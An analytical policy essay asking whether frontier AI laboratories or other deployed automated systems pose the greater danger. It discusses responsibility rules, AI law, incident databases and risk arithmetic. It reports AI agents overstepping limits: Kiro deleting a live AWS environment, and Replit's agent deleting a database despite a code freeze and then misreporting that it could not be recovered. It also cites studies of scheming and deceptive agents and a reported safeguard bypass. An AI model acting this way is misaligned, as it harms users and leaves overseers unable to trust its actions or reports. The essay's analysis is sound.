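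The prevention rule is the closest to how people usually think about causes, but it often picks out more than one party. Suppose that a bank's agents would make 100 harmful transfers in a year. Requiring a person's approval would stop 90 of them, and a more careful model would avoid 60. Those figures add up to 150, so either party alone could have prevented at least 50 of the 100 transfers. Blaming the bank for 90 and the laboratory for 60 counts those transfers twice.

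One way to decide between the laboratory and the operator is to ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, a test the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made famous in his work on accident law. The answer is often the operator, because withholding a permission costs less than retraining a model. But if thousands of operators would each have to guard against the same fault, it may be cheaper for the laboratory to fix it once.

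### The interruption at Amazon Web Services

In December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which shows customers how much they are spending on AWS, was interrupted for 13 hours. Two months later, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had caused the interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's account. Engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and it chose to delete the environment in which the service ran and rebuild it. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the change, although AWS normally required a second person's approval.

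Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. The Decoder adds that the region was in mainland China and that, according to Amazon, the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless a user changes that setting.

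The two accounts are compatible on most points. In both, permissions were too broad, and Amazon did not deny in its public statements that Kiro chose to delete the environment. It called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" because an engineer could have done the same damage with any tool or by hand. That is true, but it doesn't show whether an agent is more likely than an engineer to make that choice. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published neither the figures needed to check this nor its internal review of the incident.

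The evidence for a second incident is weaker. The newspaper's sources said another Amazon tool, Q Developer, had also caused an outage. Amazon first replied that this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

Nobody has published which model Kiro was using at the time. AWS's early 2026 documentation for Kiro, *Model selection*, lists several of Anthropic's Claude models and a default setting that chooses a model automatically. AWS describes the models behind that setting as "Claude Sonnet 4 and alike". Kiro was therefore probably running a Claude model, which would make this a case of an embedded model.

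If so, the developer rule assigns the interruption to Anthropic, which had no say in what Kiro could delete. The operator rule assigns it to AWS, which built Kiro, set its permissions and ran the service that failed. The prevention rule also assigns it mainly to AWS, since narrower permissions or a second person's approval, which AWS later made mandatory, would probably have prevented it. A model less prone to deleting things might have prevented it too, but the model's developer could not know which of AWS's environments were in live use.

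Managers' choices may also have contributed. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was monitoring their progress. Such a target gives engineers a reason to hand work to AI before anyone has decided how to supervise it, though nothing shows that it influenced this engineer.

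The choice of rule also affects published counts of AI incidents. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, focuses on Kiro's actions and mentions Amazon's explanation only in passing. The summary, which was written by an AI system, repeats the disputed claim that there were two outages. Anyone who adds up such entries to compare laboratories with other companies will count this one as harm from AI, even though better access controls would probably have prevented it.

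### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from descriptions in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software companies, was testing it on his own project. Fortune (2025) reports that he had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted his live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data, which he recovered himself.

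The OECD monitor's entry on this case, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), describes the loss as permanent, but Lemkin recovered the data. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and this error is a good reason to check such entries before relying on them.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and broken his instructions. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can give a convincing explanation of its behaviour that has little to do with the real cause, and this agent had already been wrong about the backup.

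At AWS, one company built the agent, gave it permissions and operated the service it damaged. In the Replit case, these roles were split between different parties. Lemkin gave the instructions, but Replit decided what its agent could access, and the agent relied on a language model as well as Replit's own software. The operator rule therefore assigns the harm to Replit rather than Lemkin, who had done what a careful customer could reasonably do.

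The model's behaviour also matters more here than at AWS. AWS's engineers had let Kiro make changes, whereas Lemkin had forbidden any, so an agent that obeyed him would not have deleted anything. But his freeze was only an instruction, and if Replit had kept the live database out of the agent's reach, the agent could not have deleted it even if it disobeyed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the deletion "should never be possible". NDTV (2025) reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The company began separating live databases from development databases, improved its system for restoring data and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These three changes would limit the damage from a bad decision without making the model better at deciding.

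### Can a model be safe by itself?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that we can't judge whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into giving up a password. When a criminal asks a model for a persuasive email, the text it writes may be ordinary. The harm comes from the link or attachment the criminal adds and from who receives the email, and the model may have no information about either. If the model refused every such request, it would also be useless to honest marketers.

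Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, for instance in the filters that scan incoming email. They didn't think developers should stop improving their models, but they expected that attempts to build a model that nobody could misuse would fail. They compared this to trying to build a computer that nobody could use for harm.

Their argument was mostly about misuse, but it applies to accidents too. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a normal way to repair a test system. It is a mistake only if customers depend on that environment, and the operator knows whether they do, but the developer doesn't.

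*Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, goes further and calls it a "factory-gate fallacy" to believe that a developer can finish making a product safe before it leaves the factory. Following Leveson, the writer points out that many dangerous interactions don't exist until the model is connected to the operator's data, staff and equipment, so the laboratory can't test them.

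The essay also uses work by Jens Rasmussen, who studied how organisations drift towards danger. Under pressure to save money and effort, staff gradually take shortcuts, often without anyone deciding to accept more risk. An office might at first check every payment an agent proposes, then one in ten, then only the large ones. The laboratory can't see this, so the writer wants each operator to have someone who understands AI safety and has the authority to stop a system.

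The staffing would depend on how many people a system affects. One part-time person might be enough for an internal tool that reaches fewer than a thousand people a week. For a system that reaches more than a million, or that runs critical infrastructure, the writer wants separate people to own, test and audit it.

Much of the essay's evidence comes from nine other industries, including aviation, banking and medicine, where operators have their own safety duties. The comparison with aviation gives the argument only limited support, because even a good operator depends on the developer to disclose how its product behaves. Airlines have safety staff, but Boeing had left the 737 MAX's flight-control software out of the pilots' manuals, so the airlines could not have found the fault in it.

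The writer also cites a survey by Sinch, a communications company, in which 74 per cent of organisations using AI agents to deal with customers had to withdraw one or shut it down. Among those with the most mature oversight, the figure was 81 per cent. The writer thinks this is because better oversight helps organisations notice failures. That is plausible, but these organisations may also use more agents or give them harder work, which would produce more failures.

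Some faults do seem to belong to the model, such as some agents' willingness to carry on without permission in the laboratories' own tests. The essay also accepts that when a model could help someone make a biological weapon or disable infrastructure, the laboratory's controls have to be the decisive ones, because no bank or hospital could undo the harm afterwards. Operators are therefore responsible for most ordinary failures, and laboratories for many of the events that would be catastrophic.

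### One fault in many companies

The best reply to the factory-gate essay is that operators' mistakes mostly happen one at a time, while a flaw in a popular model reaches every operator that uses it. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious failure each month. About ten will fail in an average month, and more than 25 almost never will. If they all use the same model instead, and each month it has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that makes every agent fail, the average is still ten failures a month, but all 1,000 companies fail in 1 per cent of months and none fail in the rest.

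The second situation is much more dangerous for a country. Customers of ten failed companies can go elsewhere, and specialists can help with the repairs, but there may be too few alternatives and specialists if a thousand companies fail on the same morning. Good permissions would still help, because an agent that can only make recommendations can't do much damage on its own. But every company would have to set them properly before the flaw appeared.

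Firms already worry about how little control customers have over changes to the AI they rent, and the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the problem among firms and regulators. Suppliers often introduce updates at short notice, and customers may not be able to see what has changed. Consortium members also thought that firms using different models could still have failures at the same time if those models depended on the same services.

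In the British survey, the three largest suppliers of models through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's, accounted for 54 per cent of the relationships firms reported with such suppliers. The equivalent figure for the three largest suppliers of cloud computing was 79 per cent. By this measure, firms depend more heavily on a few cloud companies than on a few laboratories. The figures count relationships, so they don't measure how many important systems would stop if one supplier failed.

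The factory-gate essay uses the same danger to support its own side. It cites research on bank networks by the economists Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, who found that dense connections absorb small losses but spread large ones. The writer concludes that nobody can manage such a risk at the laboratory alone. That seems right, but in the research one bank's failure causes the next because the banks owe one another money. A faulty model could harm a thousand companies that have no dealings with one another, and the most direct remedy would be for the laboratory to correct the model.

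### When Anthropic switched off two models

On 12 June 2026 a US government order showed, on a small scale, how a laboratory's customers all depend on it. Citing national security, the government told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it considered this necessary to comply.

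Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws. It objected that this was a poor reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But Lagarde said in October that Mythos 5, which has weaker restrictions on cybersecurity work, had remained available only to organisations that the US government had vetted (Bentzien, *EZB/Lagarde*, 2026).

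Lagarde said the financial system came through without noticeable disruption. Anthropic's other models had kept working, so many customers had an alternative. She was more worried about a future where almost every institution depends on a few models to adjust its trading or to find weaknesses in its own computers. Losing access could then threaten financial stability. ECO's *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026) reports that she wants Europe to become an essential part of the AI supply chain, so that nobody else controls its access to such tools.

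A laboratory's models are likely to become harder to replace as other companies build them into their systems. Anthropic has announced that DXC Technology, a large computer-services company, will build Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. To replace Claude in such a system, engineers would have to test the new model with the same instructions and data, and the regulator might want to see the results.

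Nothing had gone wrong with either model on 12 June, so the suspension is evidence about dependence rather than faults in AI. It also fits none of the three rules neatly, because a government made the decision, Anthropic chose how to comply, and customers had chosen whether to keep an alternative ready. Being able to switch off a model everywhere can also be useful. A laboratory that discovered a dangerous flaw in a model kept on its own computers could withdraw the model from every customer within hours, which nobody could do with an open-weight model.

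### How the law divides responsibility

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between developers and operators. It has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job.

Companies that develop general-purpose models must document them and give enough information to the businesses that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

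Under the EU AI Act, whether a use is high-risk depends on its purpose, so a company can have legal duties without training a model. Article 26 covers the *deployer*, the organisation that uses a high-risk system. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check that any data it supplies is suitable, monitor the results and keep records.

Under Article 25, a company takes on the heavier duties of a *provider*, the organisation responsible for bringing the system to market, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially changes one or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. A bank that rents a general-purpose model to score loan applicants would probably become a provider. The laboratory would keep its duties for the underlying model, so the Act applies something like the developer rule to the model and the operator rule to the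 purpose.

European governments have postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until the rules take effect, the EU can enforce the Act's duties on laboratories but not the high-risk duties on the banks and utilities that use their models. Banking and data-protection laws still apply to those companies.

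American state laws on frontier AI concentrate on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report the most serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar thresholds.

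These laws don't cover a bank that only rents a model, however much it lets the model do, or a small company that trains a narrow but dangerous one. The thresholds are a reasonable way to identify the laboratories, but a poor way to assess harm that depends on what a model is permitted to do.

In 2011 US regulators issued SR 11-7, which tells banks how to manage the risk that a model is wrong or used badly. The bank operating the model is responsible for managing that risk even if it bought the model from another company, according to the factory-gate essay. People who understand the model but did not build it must be able to challenge it, and the checks should be stricter the more the bank relies on it. Banks still named SR 11-7 as the American approach when they met the Bank of England in late 2025, according to the *Summary of AI roundtables* (Bank of England, 2026).

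Several participants in those meetings thought that the usual way of checking models would not work for much longer. It relies on understanding how a model turns its inputs into results, which nobody can yet do well for a large language model. They wanted to put more effort into testing whole systems, monitoring them and limiting what they can do. These precautions would also have helped at AWS and Replit.

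British regulators likewise hold operators responsible. The Legal 500 reports that the FCA expects senior managers to answer personally for their firms' AI systems. The FCA also plans to extend its major-incident reporting rules to serious AI failures and near misses. The reports could eventually provide a record of failures inside companies that does not depend on press coverage.

None of this deals directly with the danger that many firms will depend on one laboratory. A British law comes closer. It lets the Treasury designate a supplier a *critical third party* if the supplier's failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators can then supervise the services it provides to financial firms. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, confirmed that an AI company could qualify. Members of Parliament had urged the Treasury to designate the major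 AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026, but it had not designated any supplier when she wrote in April.

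## What evidence would decide the question?

Counts of past incidents can't show whether the laboratories or other deployed systems are the main danger. The public databases leave out most ordinary software, rely heavily on press reports and don't record how many systems were in use. Investigators could learn more by checking whether severe events are linked to the newest models or to broad permissions and shared suppliers. The answer would still depend on the probability of a very large loss that has never happened, and a few years without one are only weak evidence about that probability.

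### How the databases collect cases

The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive, work from news stories, court filings, official notices and company disclosures, and anyone can send them a report. They count events rather than articles, so ten stories about one crash make one incident. According to Atherton and McGregor (2026), *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, before adding a case an editor must establish that a specific event occurred, that it involved harm or near harm, and that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without an AI system. The AI need not be the only or main cause.

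An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker cutting power to a robot that was behaving dangerously. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't qualify, so the database can't show how often built-in safeguards work.

The AI Incident Database covers both frontier AI laboratories and other automated systems. It gives a flash crash caused by a trading algorithm as an example of an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) mentions others, including patrol robots that drove away homeless people and a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet.

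The AI Incident Database has grown quickly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 108 additions between November 2025 and January 2026, and a later roundup by Atherton lists 148 between May and July. Incident numbers in the database have since reached at least 1803. The true total may be a little lower, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicate records. New entries can also describe old events, so a rise in additions does not necessarily mean that more incidents occurred in that period.

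The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It gathers news stories automatically, and an AI system summarises and labels them. The monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November, up from about 16,358 in mid-July. That is an increase of roughly 150 cases a week, while the AIID added about 11 a week between May and July.

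Much of that gap comes from the definitions. The OECD monitor includes *hazards*, events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not done so. Recent entries include a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The monitor also labelled a global outage an AI incident even though the company denied that AI had caused it. The total has risen partly because newspapers write more about AI, and incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

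MIT's tracker has no cases of its own, so adding its total to the AIID's would count the same events twice. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that a language model sorts 1,600 of the AIID's incidents by cause, type of harm and severity. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers. The initiative reports that the tracker's model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it had not yet published the full results.

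### Who built the systems and who used them

AIID editors record who allegedly built each system and who put it to use. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses these records to rank developers. OpenAI accounts for 14 per cent of incidents involving the ten most frequently named developers, and Meta for 10 per cent. The developer is unknown in almost half of all incidents, so OpenAI's share of the whole database is probably no more than 7 or 8 per cent. The ranking covers incidents since 2015, and the agent incidents of 2026 may have changed it.

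These percentages don't separate frontier systems from other automated systems. Meta trains large models, but it also runs social networks that use other kinds of AI, and an incident involving either would count as Meta's. Atherton and McGregor warn that a high count may simply reflect a wide range of products.

MIT does not appear to publish a matching breakdown by operator. The comparison needs a table covering both developer and operator, showing how many incidents involved a laboratory running its own model, how many involved another organisation running a laboratory's model, and how many involved no laboratory at all. Incidents with no known developer would make this table very imprecise. For example, if 300 of the 1,600 incidents definitely involved a laboratory's model and 800 had no known developer, the laboratories' true share could be anywhere from 19 to 69 per cent.

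The kinds of harm in the database are also poorly suited to answering the question. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, about half of the reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images. The share of incidents that people caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and so did the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In each year, at most a few per cent of incidents happened before a system's release. Fake videos and cloned voices do real damage, but a count in which they are so common provides little evidence about either blackouts or break-ins by a laboratory's test agents.

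### Agents that disobeyed their users

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London policy group, looked for cases that journalists would probably miss. In *Scheming in the wild*, they analysed more than 183,420 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X. They looked for *scheming*, in which a system secretly pursues a goal that its developer or user did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. They scored the evidence for each case out of nine, kept the cases that scored at least five and removed duplicates.

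This left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. None was catastrophic, though some did real harm, such as the loss of important files. The monthly number was 4.9 times as high at the end as at the start, while posts discussing scheming increased only 1.7 times, so the increase is hard to explain by more discussion alone. But the researchers could not count how many tasks people gave to agents each month. If that number also rose about fivefold, each task was no more likely to go wrong in March than in October.

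Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the centre now runs an observatory, which has logged more than 1,600 loss-of-control incidents in 2026. Most came from software developers who use AI at work. The observatory expects its figures to be too low, because someone has to notice a problem, recognise that it matters and post about it on X. A hospital or a bank would probably not publish its agent's mistakes there. Screenshots can also be faked, though a link to a saved conversation is much harder to forge.

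The same events can produce very different totals. The centre counted 698 incidents, but OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records the whole study as one entry. Under the AIID's rules, a study that reports a pattern without identifying individual events is an "issue" and is not added to the incident count.

METR looked for more serious misbehaviour by agents, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and did something deceptive. In five, it took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent managed to disable its monitors or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

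Of those 44 cases, 18 came from METR's own tests, chosen by METR as the most interesting of a larger number. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic accounts for most of the public cases largely because it published more. A company that kept its failures private would look safer on this list. METR also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

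### What the counts leave out

Press coverage affects all the large databases. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told TIME that the world's reporting on AI harm is "a fraction of the lived realities" of the people affected. He and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, well-known companies and English-language news. Reporters may never hear about bad advice from an insurer's unnamed program, even if the same advice from ChatGPT would make the news.

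AI incident databases mostly omit failures of ordinary software. The FirstEnergy alarm failure, the CrowdStrike update and the 2025 AWS outage involved no AI as the AI Incident Database (AIID) defines it. The AIID normally excludes even outages of AI services unless somebody documents serious consequences. The databases therefore lack some of the best evidence that other automated systems are the greater danger.

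An incident count also needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks performed or hours in operation. If one company's agents cause 50 incidents in a billion tasks and another's cause five in ten million, the first company has ten times as many incidents but a tenth of the rate per task. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a denominator. Nobody publishes one for most of the systems in the database.

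Confidential failures are harder to correct for. The European Union and California require some developers to report serious incidents, but TIME points out that only the worst cases meet the threshold. Australia announced in November that a new AI regulator would require rapid reporting, according to the OECD monitor. Such reports would help most if regulators published at least the totals and required operators as well as developers to report.

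Comparing independent lists of incidents could help to roughly estimate how many are uncounted. Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 20 appear on both. The second list includes 20 of the 100 incidents on the first, so it seems to contain about a fifth of all incidents. If its 80 are a fifth of the total, there have been about 400 incidents, and the two lists together include only 160 of them.

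Researchers can estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. This works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. MIT's tracker can't be compared with the AI Incident Database (AIID) in this way because it takes all its cases from there. Posts on X would be better, but famous incidents tend to appear in both places, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

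More complete records would still lack detail. *From Incidents to Insights* relays the criticism that news reports rarely tell developers enough to avoid repeating a mistake. The AIID began adding responses from developers and operators, as cybersecurity databases do, but this had not worked well. A press report that an agent deleted a database may omit which model it used or what permissions it had, facts that would help to settle this argument.

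### Comparing frequent losses with a rare one

Even a perfect record of past harm would not give the expected harm in the near term, because there could be a risk of a rare disaster that has not happened yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other deployed systems cause ten accidents a year at $1 billion each, while frontier systems cause no ordinary losses but have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Both groups would then have an expected harm of $10 billion a year.

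The *break-even probability* is the yearly chance of the disaster at which the two groups are equal. Call the yearly ordinary loss L, the size of the rare loss D and its yearly probability p. The expected rare loss is p × D. It equals the ordinary loss when p × D = L, so p = L ÷ D. With ordinary losses of $10 billion a year, the break-even probability depends on the size of the disaster:

| Size of the rare loss | Break-even probability per year |
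|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 1% |
| $10 trillion | 0.1% |

Two people who both put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.5 per cent could therefore disagree about which group is worse. If one expects the disaster to cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is $50 billion a year, five times the ordinary losses. If the other expects it to cost $100 billion, the expected loss is only $500 million a year.

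A fairer calculation includes ordinary losses and a possible disaster for both groups. Suppose other deployed systems also have a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster, which adds $2.5 billion to their expected harm and brings it to $12.5 billion. Suppose, too, that frontier systems cause $1 billion of ordinary losses. The two groups would then be equal if the expected loss from a frontier disaster were $11.5 billion, which raises the break-even probability of a $1 trillion disaster to 1.15 per cent.

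Even if the two sources carried equal expected harm, the record of events would not show it. If the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one in three years is about 3 per cent. In the other 97 per cent of cases, the record at the end of 2029 would show about thirty ordinary accidents and no disaster, and most people would conclude that other deployed systems had been the main danger.

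Some people would also deny that these two losses are equally bad. A country can insure against accidents costing $10 billion a year and repair the damage, but it might never fully recover from losing $1 trillion at once. Giving extra weight to losses of that kind lowers the break-even probability. The calculation also needs a way to compare deaths with money, and a different choice of method could change the result.

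The laboratories have published little that would help quantify the danger. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies in which twelve AI companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. They think a company should state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25 per cent on this. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them.

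A company that committed itself to a numerical limit on the risk it will accept would have to estimate the risk it actually poses to know whether it was within the limit. Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than behaviour, so some companies may have made such estimates privately. If so, publishing them would inform this debate more than adding many more entries to an incident database.

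### What a clean record can tell us

The fact that frontier systems have not caused a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that the yearly chance is small. If the yearly chance is p, and each year is independent, the chance of three years in a row without a catastrophe is (1 − p)³. At 95 per cent confidence, we can rule out any value of p that would give such a record less than a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − p)³ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 0.63, so three years without a catastrophe are still consistent with a yearly chance of up to about 63 per cent.

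Longer records help, but slowly:

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly chance still allowed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| About 300 | 1% |

We can't tell from the record alone whether the chance is 50 per cent or one in a million. It may be far below 63 per cent, but anyone who thinks it is small must have other reasons. Those reasons may be good. Engineers can judge whether a bridge will stand for 300 years without waiting to see, because they understand steel and can test it. We understand the behaviour of large AI models much less well.

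The same arithmetic applies to ordinary automation, which has a longer record. Thirty years without a catastrophe would be more informative than three, but power grids and payment systems have changed during that time, and more organisations now share the same suppliers, so the earlier years are weaker evidence about current risk. This problem is worse for frontier systems because the models change much faster.

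Counting smaller incidents does not get round this, because splitting a catastrophe-free period into separate incidents adds no information about catastrophes. Suppose that laboratories' agents break into outside systems 20 times a year for three years, and none of the 60 break-ins becomes a catastrophe. At 95 per cent confidence, up to 4.9 per cent of such break-ins could still be catastrophic. With 20 break-ins a year, this gives a yearly chance of catastrophe of up to 63 per cent, the same limit as from the three years alone.

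Studying how close each break-in came to disaster would add some evidence. Suppose investigators find that a catastrophe would have required the agent to get past three more barriers, each of which fails one time in ten. If the barriers are independent, one break-in in 1,000 would become a catastrophe, and 20 break-ins a year would mean a yearly chance of about 2 per cent. But the barriers might not be independent, since one stolen password might open all three. To find out, an investigator would have to examine the actual systems rather than rely on a one-paragraph database entry.

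### Which danger can the next safeguard reduce?

A government with a limited budget needs to know how much harm one more safeguard would prevent, because the larger danger isn't always the one that money can reduce most.

Suppose that frontier systems cause $4 billion of expected harm a year, other deployed systems cause $10 billion, and a government has $200 million to spend on prevention. Better checks for ordinary software would prevent 2 per cent of the harm from other systems, or $200 million a year. Monitoring the laboratories' agents would prevent a quarter of the harm from frontier systems, or $1 billion a year. In this example, the government would prevent five times as much harm by spending the money on the laboratories, even though they are the smaller danger.

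The result could easily be the opposite. The first safeguards an organization adds tend to be cheaper and prevent more harm than later ones. A company that doesn't yet release updates in stages might prevent a great deal of harm by doing so, at almost no cost. But a laboratory that already monitors its agents closely might have to spend heavily for a small improvement.

Some safeguards reduce the danger from both sources. A hospital that can work for three days without its main computers is better protected against both a faulty update and an attacker who uses a frontier model. A government could support such safeguards without deciding which source is more dangerous. For choices that do depend on the answer, the most useful evidence would compare outcomes at similar organisations with and without a safeguard. Incident databases can't provide this because they don't include the organisations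 where nothing went wrong.

### Observations that would favour each view

The two views predict different things about the next few years. Three observations would favour the view that the laboratories are the main danger:

- Severe events happen that need the newest models, so that neither older models nor ordinary software could have caused them.
- These events start soon after a laboratory releases a more capable model.
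- They become rarer when a laboratory withholds the model, and more common when access returns.

Two others would favour the view that other deployed systems are the main danger:

- Severe events continue at the same rate where nobody is using the newest models, either to run the systems or to attack them.
- The damage depends on what a system has permission to do and how tightly it is coupled to others, while the capability of the model makes little difference.

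To find out whether an attack needed the newest model, investigators could copy the victim's network and let an older model attack the copy. If the older model succeeds in most attempts, the newest one was convenient but not necessary. But attackers often delete their logs, and a victim may never learn which model the attackers used.

Timing can also mislead. A laboratory may release a model in the same month that software companies rush out updates to prepare for it, and the updates could cause outages by themselves. If open-weight models acquire a skill some months after the laboratories' models do, the first wave of serious attacks might come long after the original release and still be due in large part to it.

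The clearest test would be a period when a laboratory withholds a model. Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 lasted 18 days, which was too short to be informative. If a model contributed to ten severe attacks a year, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in that time even if the suspension had no effect. Customers could also switch to other models. A better opportunity comes when a laboratory first restricts a skill to a small group and later opens it to everyone, as long as someone counts attacks the same way before and after. But defenders gain access too, so the attack rate could stay flat even if the skill greatly helped both attackers and defenders.

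Because there are few severe events, it is difficult to establish that their rate has not changed. If severe outages average 20 a year, chance alone will usually produce anything between about 12 and 29, so a single year with 15 or 26 would not show whether the rate had changed. CISA's comparison of one week in November with the previous 52 weeks had the same problem on a smaller scale. Several years of counts, weighted by how many people each outage affected, would be much more convincing.

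For the last observation, researchers could sort comparable incidents by the capability of the model and the permissions it had. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the average damage:

| | Narrow permissions | Broad permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Newest model | $20,000 | $2 million |

Here, broader permissions multiply the damage by 100, while the newest model only doubles it. That result would strongly support those who worry about how organisations use automation. If the older model instead caused $10,000 of damage with narrow permissions and $20,000 with broad ones, and the newest caused $1 million and $2 million, the laboratories would look more important.

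The figures might also show little damage in every case except the newest model with broad permissions. Capability and permissions would then both be necessary for substantial damage, and the result would favor neither side. Companies may also give more capable models broader permissions, and researchers would have to account for this because it would make the two effects hard to separate.

Some events will fit both lists. If criminals use a new model to break into a cloud company that serves thousands of hospitals, they may have needed the model, but most of the damage would come from the hospitals' dependence on one company. An investigator could ask whether the attack would have happened without the model, and how much damage it would have done if the hospitals had not all used the same supplier. The answers would be more useful than assigning the event to one list.

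### Which data exist and which are missing

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in policy on general-purpose AI. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio's group also found little systematic data on the frequency or severity of harm from AI-generated scams, blackmail and similar crimes, although individual cases are well documented. Since the data are poor even for these frequent crimes, they are unlikely to be good for rarer events.

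For the comparison between the laboratories and everyone else, the gaps are larger:

| Evidence needed | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Past harm from both groups | AIID and OECD records of AI incidents; inquiries into some large software failures | One database that covers AI and ordinary software by the same rules |
| How often each group fails | Counts of incidents and crashes | Tasks, hours or miles for most systems |
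| Who was responsible | Developer and operator fields in the AIID | The developer in almost half of cases; a published table that combines the fields |
| Near misses | METR's 44 cases and the posts on X | Failures that companies keep private |
| Whether an event needed a new model | Laboratory tests of what models can do | The model and permissions involved in most real events |
| The chance of a catastrophe | Private estimates, perhaps | Published estimates with the reasoning behind them |

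Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to close. Laboratories already charge customers by usage, so they could publish monthly counts of agent tasks. Banks and utilities could report the same figures for other automated systems, though they would first have to agree on what counts as a task. Accident investigators could name any model involved in every report and list the permissions it had.

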